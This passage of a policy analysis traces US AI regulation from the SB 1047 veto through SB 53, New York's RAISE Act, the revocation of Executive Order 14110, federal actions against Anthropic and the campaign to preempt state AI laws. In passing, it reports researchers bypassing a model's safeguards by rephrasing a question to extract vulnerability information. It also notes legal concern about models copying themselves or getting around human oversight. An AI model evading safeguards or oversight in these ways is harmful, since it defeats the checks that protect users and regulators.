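Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom would have signed a broader bill, but he took seriously the governor's apparent preference for regulating particular uses of AI. He warned the bill's opponents that if Newsom pursued that approach, the rules would come back "wrong" rather than "stronger". He expected an ever-growing list of things that AI systems must and must not do, much like the EU AI Act. He thought such rules would burden small firms and ordinary users and do nothing about the most dangerous models. He allowed that Newsom might still support a better bill the next year.

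Others thought the veto was sensible. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San Jose, had urged Newsom to concentrate on demonstrated harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. She thought AI safety science was too young to support the bill's technical requirements. The column in Communications of the ACM also argued that legislation should rest on evidence of actual or imminent harm, "not conjecture". On this view, the threat was pushing companies to spend money on safeguards that nobody yet knew how to specify, and ending it did more good than harm. But the column added that California might have to lead, because the Trump administration was less likely to be concerned with the systemic risks of AI.

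Lawyers warned companies to expect more AI legislation after the veto. Jeremy Kudon, who helps companies pass and shape state legislation, said in Orrick's *SB 1047* (2024) that the veto was "not going to be the final word". He expected 600 to 800 AI bills a year across the states, perhaps 100 or 200 of them comprehensive. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024) told developers that they would have to regulate themselves in the meantime and prepare for further legislation. Law firms sell advice on new laws, so they have some interest in predicting many of them. Still, companies were hearing this within two weeks of the veto from lawyers they pay for accurate advice.

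### SB 53

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another safety bill by Wiener. Newsom's expert group had published a report that spring, and *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, described it as the basis of the new law. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, called the report a "roadmap". He was willing to treat it as the evidence he had asked for in 2024.

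The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies mostly on disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must then comply with it. Most leading developers already had such policies, according to the law's findings. The company decides most of the framework's content and can rewrite it, if it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives a reason. It can't mislead the public about the risks or about whether it is following its framework, an honesty requirement that Anthropic had valued in SB 1047.

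Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 53 goes beyond SB 1047 in one respect, by requiring large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

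Developers who relied on Newsom's veto message would have spent the following year preparing for a different law from SB 53. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's yearly audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, none of which the message had objected to. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although regulation by computing power was Newsom's first criticism. It still excludes small models and applies regardless of how a model is used, both of which he had also criticised.

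This suggests that the detailed objections in a veto message are a poor guide to the next bill. Newsom's general statement that there would be safety protocols was more accurate. The change does not prove that he was insincere in 2024. A year had passed without action from Congress, and he may have changed his mind.

Anthropic supported SB 53, a lighter version of SB 1047, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Three other business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further, although some of the groups may not have had time to react to the latest changes.

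### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill on frontier models, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Newsom could not ask for changes to a bill after the legislature had sent it to him, but a New York governor can, as the legislative tracking firm MultiState (2025) explained. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", but she signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

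The amendments brought the law close to California's. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reported that they replaced a test based on computing costs with one based on $500 million in revenue and reduced the penalties. Legislators had already removed a requirement for independent audits. In some ways New York still goes further than California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that large developers must file disclosure statements every two years and pay for the office that supervises them. That office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which can write new reporting rules without further legislation.

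| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety policy | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
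| Other main duties | Shutdown ability, testing before release, no release of unreasonably risky models | Report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use | Disclosure statements every two years, fees for the regulator |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None required | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Required |
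| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, for harm or an imminent threat | $1 million | $1 million per violation |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 for audits and the main penalties | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The penalty figures for the two enacted laws come from BillTrack50 and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties under SB 53 since January 2026, but New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until it takes effect in January 2027.

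### How the predictions turned out

Kudon was right that more bills were coming. MultiState tracked 1,102 AI-related bills in the 2025 state sessions, well above the range he predicted. Only a dozen of them, in nine states, were safety bills like SB 1047. The total was the wrong number for a developer to worry about, because two laws in two large states mattered more to it than the other thousand bills.

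The wave of use-based rules that Mowshowitz feared did not arrive in 2025. MultiState had predicted that broad consumer protection bills modeled on Colorado's law would dominate that year. It counted 33 of them, but they made little progress, and Colorado postponed its own law. Mowshowitz was more accurate about Newsom's motives. He had doubted that SB 1047's narrow focus on large models was Newsom's real objection, and Newsom later signed a law with the same focus.

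Leicht was wrong about computing thresholds, at least in California, where the legislature reused the same number within a year. He has a better case that opposition hardened, given that industry groups fought SB 53 and a federal campaign sought to displace state laws. His fear that the veto would discourage foreign governments is harder to test, because laws that were never proposed leave no record. As for Marcus, someone was willing to regulate Silicon Valley, but the maximum fine is negligible for a frontier developer.

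Those who welcomed the veto got much of what they wanted, including an expert report followed by a law with lighter duties, but not the federal solution Lofgren had sought. Newsom justified SB 53 partly by the lack of national standards, but promised to align it with any future ones that matched its protections.

### Failed, weakened or bargained down

SB 53 became law exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047, so it is hard to say that the threat failed. The effective delay was even shorter, because SB 1047's main penalties and its audits would have started on 1 January 2026, the same month SB 53 took effect. Some of SB 1047's other duties would have applied earlier, so the veto did give developers extra time without legal obligations.

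The threat in SB 53 was much weaker than the one in SB 1047. For a model that cost $500 million in computing power, SB 1047 allowed a first penalty of up to $50 million, fifty times the maximum under SB 53. But SB 53's penalty applies to non-compliance itself. After the August amendments, a developer that broke SB 1047's rules without causing or imminently threatening harm could face a court order but no civil penalty. A company that fails to publish its framework therefore faces a greater financial risk under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047.

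SB 1047 may have had the effect of an opening bid, although it would be strange to describe its final text as one, since Wiener had already conceded a great deal by August 2024 and got a veto anyway. California had no deal like New York's, where the governor openly traded her signature for amendments. But after a year of argument about audits and penalties in the tens of millions of dollars, California's later law, which was built on disclosure, looked moderate. The Daily Journal called it a compromise, and Anthropic, which had been unsure about SB 1047, supported it.

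Developers also learned different things from the two procedures. From December 2025, a company could be nearly certain that New York would have a law and that it would be milder than the bill the legislature had passed. After Newsom's veto, companies in California had to guess for a year whether the state would pass a law and how strict it would be.

A developer that did nothing during that year lost little. SB 53 took effect about three months after it was signed, which is enough time to revise a document, and several companies already had a suitable one. A developer that had set up independent audits only to satisfy SB 1047 would have spent money on something neither state ended up requiring. If companies learned from this, they would now consider a California safety bill more likely to become law in some form, and expect the final version to require much less than the first draft.

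That second expectation could prove complacent. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), and New York's regulator can add reporting duties on its own authority. Both laws can therefore become stricter without another fight on the scale of the one over SB 1047, and New York's can do so without a legislative vote.

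## The revocation of Executive Order 14110 and the federal interventions that followed

### What the order asked of developers

Executive Order 14110 covered subjects ranging from DNA screening to labels for AI-generated images, but only a few of its paragraphs imposed duties on frontier developers. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general AI model powerful enough to threaten national security (Federal Register, 2023). The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

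Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected the training runs and weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, a company had to report anything it had already found about several dangers, including whether its model could help make biological weapons, exploit software vulnerabilities or copy itself.

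These duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later used, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The smallest cluster covered by this requirement would have needed about eleven and a half days at full capacity to reach 10²⁶ operations.

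The reporting duties were much lighter than those in SB 1047. They gave the government no power to stop a training run or a release, and a company that had not yet tested its model had no results to report. But the regulatory threat to companies went beyond these duties, because the order also started work on further rules. It asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate the training, release and use of models that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction, including requirements for safety evaluations. It also told officials to take steps to make AI safety guidelines mandatory in critical infrastructure.

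### Duties in force and a rule that was only proposed

Commerce quickly used its new authority, sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Those companies had to report from that date.

On 11 September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed turning the survey into a permanent rule. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, then answer detailed questions within 30 days. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them.

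The bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all the new respondents combined, about the work of two or three full-time employees. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the lowest threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". These are the regulator's own estimates, and they exclude anything companies might have spent on testing to avoid filing an embarrassing report. Even if the true burden were ten times higher, it would be trivial for companies of this size.

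The law firm Hinckley Allen's note on Commerce's proposed rule, *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, warned of civil and criminal penalties for companies that failed to comply. The firm expected a final rule "in the coming months", but Commerce had not issued one by the time President Trump took office. The new administration could therefore leave the rule unfinished instead of having to repeal it.

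The bureau said it would keep the reports confidential but use them partly to assess "whether action is needed" to make the defence industry's products safe and reliable. Opponents of the rule could reasonably see it as the first step towards controls on the models themselves. Supporters could favour it for the same reason, since a government that knows nothing about the most capable models is badly placed to regulate them sensibly.

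### What ended and what survived

The White House gave no reason specific to AI when it revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revoking order's opening paragraph criticised diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy. Three days later, the White House gave its reason in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which described existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and set the goal of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI.

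Executive Order 14179 required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new goal. Where that would take time, agencies were to grant every exemption the law allowed. In January 2025, a developer could not tell which measures would survive, but it could be fairly sure that nobody would press it for overdue reports. The order also called for an AI action plan within 180 days.

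| Measure | Position before the revocation | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on training, weights and red-team tests | Commerce collected them by mandatory survey from January 2024 | The order behind them ended |
| Permanent quarterly reporting | Proposed in September 2024 | Unfinished when the order ended |
| Rules for cloud companies with foreign customers | The order told Commerce to propose them | The instruction ended, but the national emergency over cyberattacks behind it continued |
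| Budget office memoranda on the government's own AI | In force | Trump ordered revisions within 60 days |
| AI Safety Institute | Operating within Commerce | Renamed and redirected in June 2025 |
| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Announced in August 2024 | Renegotiated, and three more companies joined |

The institute survived, but in June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as a break with a past in which regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". Yet CAISI kept much of the institute's work, including making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating their models for demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also gained the task of guarding American technology against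 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

Companies kept cooperating with CAISI, the centre housed at NIST. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had continued after being renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

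So mandatory reporting stopped, while voluntary testing grew. Testing gives officials a much closer look at a model than a written report does. The dates fit two explanations for this growth. One is that developers never needed the threat of a rule to cooperate, because the government is a large customer and has expertise in weapons and cyberattacks that they lack. The other is that the three new companies signed because they saw a new threat coming. By May 2026, the Pentagon had already acted against Anthropic, and the White House was working on an order about testing models before release.

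### How much of a surprise it was

The Republican Party's platform promised in July 2024 to repeal the order, so anyone following the election campaign knew it was in danger. Some people worried about AI risk had seen the weakness of such measures earlier. In October 2023, one supporter of a worldwide pause in AI development wrote that he would consider a pause bad if it relied on executive orders likely to be revoked when the other party took power, was enforced inconsistently, and didn't affect progress in hardware or algorithms.

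A reversal that people expect should change their beliefs very little on the day it happens. Suppose a developer thought in October 2024 that Trump had an even chance of winning and, if he won, a 90 per cent chance of revoking the order, while his opponent would certainly keep it. The developer would have put the chance of revocation at 45 per cent. Trump's victory would have raised it by 45 percentage points, to 90 per cent, and the revocation itself would have added only the last 10.

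Comparing what developers did just before and just after 20 January 2025 would therefore miss most of the effect. Starting from election day would be better in principle, but the election also changed what companies expected on taxes, tariffs, energy and antitrust, so it would be hard to tell which change they were responding to.

A developer that took the campaign pledge seriously would also have treated the order as temporary from the start. It would have filled in the survey because it had to, but been slow to build a permanent reporting department for a rule that might not outlast the election. Hinckley Allen's forecast of a final rule within months was useful to such a company only if the rule arrived before the inauguration or the order's supporters won.

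Some of what followed was harder to predict from the campaign promise to repeal the order. A company that took the promise at face value might have expected the testing institute to disappear too. It also could not have inferred from the promise what the federal government might do to an individual developer even without a standing AI rule.

### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two then fell out over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

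In February 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. The label keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and bars defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. The label rested on two legal designations, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

Anthropic won one case over its designation as a supply chain risk and lost the other. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate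 Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review. Seven months after the dispute became public, the Pentagon could still exclude the company.

The Pentagon's position is partly reasonable. An army can't easily rely on a supplier that might restrict a product in the middle of an operation, whatever the supplier's motives, and any customer may choose whom to buy from. But the Pentagon also limited what other companies could buy from Anthropic for defence work, and a judge found that one of its two designations punished Anthropic for its views.

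A developer could not have predicted this from Executive Order 14110 or any proposed AI law. The trouble arose from a limit on dangerous uses, the kind of restriction that safety advocates ask developers to adopt. A competitor could conclude that such limits are damaging to a developer if they conflict with what the Pentagon wants or, more narrowly, that a developer should settle the terms of use before taking a military contract.

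### A voluntary order on testing before release

In the spring of 2026 the White House drafted an order that asked companies for 90 days of access to new advanced models before public release. It shelved the draft after the industry complained of overregulation, and the version Trump signed on 2 June asked for 30 days, according to Defense One (2026). The signed order also barred federal agencies from imposing licensing or preclearance requirements on AI products.

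Outsiders did not know how strict the order would be until the White House released it. Earlier that day, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* told investors that the order might require companies to share new models with the government. The released order contained no binding rule, so an investor who had bet on one that morning would have lost.

Executive Order 14409 focuses on cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explained that a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities decides whether the model is covered, and that the order left agencies to define a covered model by 1 August. The 30-day period for finding dangers comes before a company gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The service said the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take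 part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if 30 days were too short.

Executive Order 14409 assigns some tasks similar to those in Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked, but it obtains information differently. The earlier order made companies report their own test results, while the new one invites them to let officials examine the model itself. This is more intrusive for companies that agree, but those that refuse face no formal consequences. The Congressional Research Service also saw a shift from safety, meaning making models behave as people intend, towards security against attackers.

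Frontier developers had reason to be reassured in early June. After the industry complained, the government had cut the proposed access period by two-thirds, kept it voluntary and ruled out licences. On 5 June the president went further, issuing a memorandum that directed national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models broadly available to agency staff.

### Commerce takes on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

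Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and had taken them offline by Friday. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had ordered the company to prevent foreign nationals from using the models, and that Anthropic complied by withdrawing them altogether. The company presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

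The reported reason was security. Chow (2026) wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Other accounts traced the discovery to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a seller of rival models. Roytburg (2026) cited media reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question, and had taken this finding to the White House. Some of those reports said the researchers had told Anthropic first.

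Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same things without anyone tricking them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but dozens of security executives from outside the company backed it in a letter that called the capability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode who signed the letter, told Roytburg that no useful model is ever fully secure against people who try to get around its safeguards. In his view, the normal remedy is to report a flaw to the company and let the company fix it. He also objected that withdrawing the models took them away from defenders as well as attackers.

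Wysopal also objected to the procedure, saying, "There's nothing open and public about how we are determining this." David Linthicum, a technology analyst, expected the quarrel to end quickly and recur within weeks. He thought this way of regulating would have a "chilling effect" on research and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model.

Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the models went offline. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department had finished reviewing its national security concerns and that Anthropic had worked with the government. Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the government had still not told the company why it imposed the restrictions. Both accounts can be true, since a company can cooperate with officials without learning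 why they acted. If Zafar is right, neither Anthropic nor its competitors learned what a developer should do differently next time.

The restriction came ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which forbade agencies from requiring AI companies to get approval in advance. Commerce may have complied with the order's wording, since it acted against models that were already on sale. But that difference matters little to a developer planning a release. A company that relied on the order to predict federal action would have been wrong within two weeks.

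### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) The White House added deadlines on 3 December. It said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

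The accord revived the outside audits that California and New York had left out of their laws. A developer that had set up audits for SB 1047 and dropped them after the veto would have to start again, at the request of a president who had come to office promising less regulation. The companies also have to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards arrive, so the first audit contracts may have to allow for requirements not yet written.

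The accord at least has dates and named commitments, so developers can prepare for it, as they could not for the order on Fable 5. It is less clear what a company risks by missing a deadline, because the commitments are voluntary. But a company that remembers June may doubt that it could refuse without consequences. If so, the government's discretionary power gives the accord some of the force that a statute would have had, although companies would be complying partly to stay on good terms with the administration. That motive could encourage real audits or merely visible ones.

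### Less constraint or less predictable constraint

The revocation seems to have lowered the constraint that developers expected. Mandatory reports stopped, the quarterly rule never became final, and the work on further regulation lost its mandate. The White House later ruled out licensing and, in a December 2025 order, opposed state AI laws as well. People who had feared or hoped that Executive Order 14110 was the start of a heavy federal regime now had less reason to expect one. Both groups were talking mainly about rules that might have followed, because the reports themselves burdened developers so little.

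On another reading, the revocation replaced a known rule with discretionary action that is harder to prepare for. A company that no longer has to file reports but now fears a shutdown could be more constrained than before. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would lose $40 million for every day its newest models were unavailable. An 18-day shutdown would cost it $720 million, so even a 5 per cent chance of one in the coming year amounts to an expected loss of $36 million. At an assumed $200 an hour, the reporting rule would have cost the whole industry $1 million a year.

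Whether that fear makes the company behave more safely depends on what triggers a shutdown. If $10 million of better safeguards would cut the chance of a shutdown from 5 per cent to 3, they would save $14.4 million on average and be worth buying. If officials act on rivals' complaints or political grievances, the same safeguards might not change the chance at all, and the company would do better to spend the money on its relations with Washington. Being careful might even hurt the company, because if refusing certain military uses raised the chance from 5 per cent to 6, that would cost it $7.2 million on average.

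The two cases from 2026 have different implications for developers. In the Pentagon dispute, a limit on dangerous uses led to the penalty. In the Commerce case, the reported trigger was a weakness in the safeguards, so a developer could sensibly respond by testing them harder and showing officials the results before release, which is roughly what an advocate of safety rules would want. But if the security executives were right that every capable model has such weaknesses, no affordable amount of testing would have protected Anthropic from the order. Its long-standing testing agreement with the government did not prevent the order either.

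The idea of an exchange also overstates what the revocation did. Trump could have restricted an export or labeled a supplier with Executive Order 14110 still in place. The two readings are separate claims, one about the rules his administration dropped and the other about the powers it chose to use.

One version of the second reading avoids this problem. Under the old order, Commerce would have received companies' own findings on whether their models could discover and exploit software vulnerabilities, the capability at issue in June 2026. Officials who already had those findings might have been less alarmed by a report from Amazon, or might have raised their concerns before the release. This is plausible, but the voluntary agreements gave the government a way to get the same information and more, so missing reports can't be the whole explanation.

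The effect probably differed between companies. Anthropic had the most reason to expect further trouble, because it was already in court against the Pentagon when Commerce acted. Meta or Google could have seen the episode as a feud that did not concern them, in which case the constraint they expected fell with the revocation and stayed low until the accord. Linthicum's prediction that OpenAI would hesitate over its next release assumes instead that competitors thought the episode did concern them. A company that thought so would have had good reason to delay spending on any particular safeguard, because it could not know which one the next official would ask about.

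## The campaign to block state AI laws

### Two defeats in Congress

Once the Trump administration had stopped most federal rulemaking on AI, the states were the main source of binding AI rules in the United States. Republicans in Congress soon tried to block those rules. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, with no federal rules to replace it. Tene wrote in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that the moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills then in state legislatures. Most of those bills would have failed anyway. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026).

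The sponsors chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Every provision in a budget bill has to concern federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to broadband grants, which drew new opposition. Some Republicans already thought their states had AI laws worth keeping, and now they also objected that the moratorium put the popular grants at risk, Axios (2025) reported. The opponents came to include legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy.

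Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would block state laws on online child safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some of these laws. She then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

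The 99-1 vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to remove it after the deal collapsed, so we can't tell from the vote how many senators would have accepted a milder version. Some opponents were also open to federal rules. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said that removing the moratorium would let senators work together on a federal framework.

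Supporters tried again that autumn, this time by seeking to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. State politicians of both parties objected. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, called preemption without a federal standard "legislative malpractice" (Whitford 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*). In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill was not the "best place" for preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blamed both failures on the lack of a meaningful federal standard. But LawAI, a legal research group, thought that even an attempt to trade preemption for federal rules would most likely fail, given the filibuster and the number of interest groups to satisfy.

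### What the December 2025 order could do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, days after Scalise gave up. The order directs officials to make state AI laws harder to enact or enforce. It could not override those laws itself, because Congress has not given the president that power. Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order does not purport to preempt anything.

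The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. One of the two arguments it suggested rests on the "dormant commerce clause", a doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade between states, even where Congress has passed no law. Courts derive it from Congress's constitutional power over that trade. Bullock thought the argument would probably fail against the best-known AI laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that state laws challenged on this ground are generally valid unless they deliberately favour local businesses, and California's safety law treats developers in Texas and San Francisco alike.

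Advocates of preemption prefer a 1970 case in which the court struck down an Arizona rule requiring growers to pack their cantaloupes in the state. The court asked whether the rule's burden on trade was "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But the only benefit Arizona could cite was to its growers' reputation, and the court expressly set safety laws apart. To win on this ground, the government would have to persuade a judge that an AI safety law does little for safety, a judgement courts usually leave to legislatures.

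The other argument is that existing federal regulations already displace the state laws. But few federal AI regulations exist for the state laws to conflict with, partly because the administration had cancelled work on more.

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to list "onerous" state laws, and much of the rest of the order depended on that list. It would provide possible targets for the task force and determine which states lost broadband money. Its publication would also start a 90-day clock for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones. Jenner & Block (2026) reported in May that Commerce had still not published the list.

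Frontier developers could not tell whether the list would include the laws that mattered most to them. A leaked draft of the order had attacked California's SB 53 by name and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risks, but the signed version omitted both passages. Bullock took this to mean that an attack on SB 53 had gone from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". In February 2026, two Republican members of Congress asked Commerce to put New York's RAISE Act on the list.

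About $21 billion was at stake, roughly half of a $42.45 billion broadband programme. States had hoped to spend this money on things other than building networks. S&P Global reported estimates that most states stood to receive hundreds of millions of dollars, and Texas and North Carolina more than $1 billion each. Under the order, every federal agency was also to consider whether it could attach similar conditions to its other grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep its grant by promising not to enforce the law while the money lasted. For a company, this would be an unusual reversal, because the law would stay on the books and could be enforced again when the grant ended.

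Bullock thought the funding conditions were the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation, especially in small conservative states with many rural voters. California and New York could afford to do without the money, so the funding threat was weakest against the two states whose laws then most constrained frontier developers. The threat also looked legally uncertain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee in February 2026 that he would spend the money "according to the statute". When a senator asked how the order fitted with that statute, Lutnick said he was not familiar enough with the matter to answer.

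### Colorado and Minnesota

The order named only one state law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which tried to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and lending. The White House claimed that the law might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results between groups. The legislature had already postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case.

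Proskauer, a law firm that advises employers, thought the Justice Department's challenge to Colorado's AI law was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended disparities between races and sexes while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. It did not rely on either of the arguments suggested in the order.

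No court ruled on this, because Colorado replaced the law first. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reported that Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law mostly requires companies to give people notice. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argued that the state had shifted its focus from the technology to the effects of using it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended because of the xAI suit, while the state's attorney general prepared detailed rules.

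Colorado is not a clear victory for the order, because the state had its own reasons to retreat. Polis had signed the original law with reservations. Legislators were already trying to amend it before xAI sued, and Proskauer read the suit as a sign that people doubted they would manage it in time. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, was also sceptical of the law. When the Justice Department intervened, Jenner & Block predicted that he might hold off enforcement partly to "mollify the federal government". Federal pressure probably gave legislators a deadline and an excuse, but it is much less clear that they would have kept the old law without it.

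On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that the order had told it to issue by March. The draft still described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation, although Colorado had repealed that law seven weeks earlier (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC told the commission that it had no power to preempt state law at all, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

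Minnesota went ahead with a ban on AI tools that "nudify" people in photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation from 1 August 2026. xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the ban violated free speech, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after it passed to sue. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

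The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. Bullock had warned that the order's exception for child safety covered only the proposal to Congress, not the lawsuits or the funding conditions. The Minnesota filing suggests that he read the exception correctly. It also gives companies a reason not to wait in the hope that a court will strike a law down, because a court may hold the delay against them.

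### What the states did anyway

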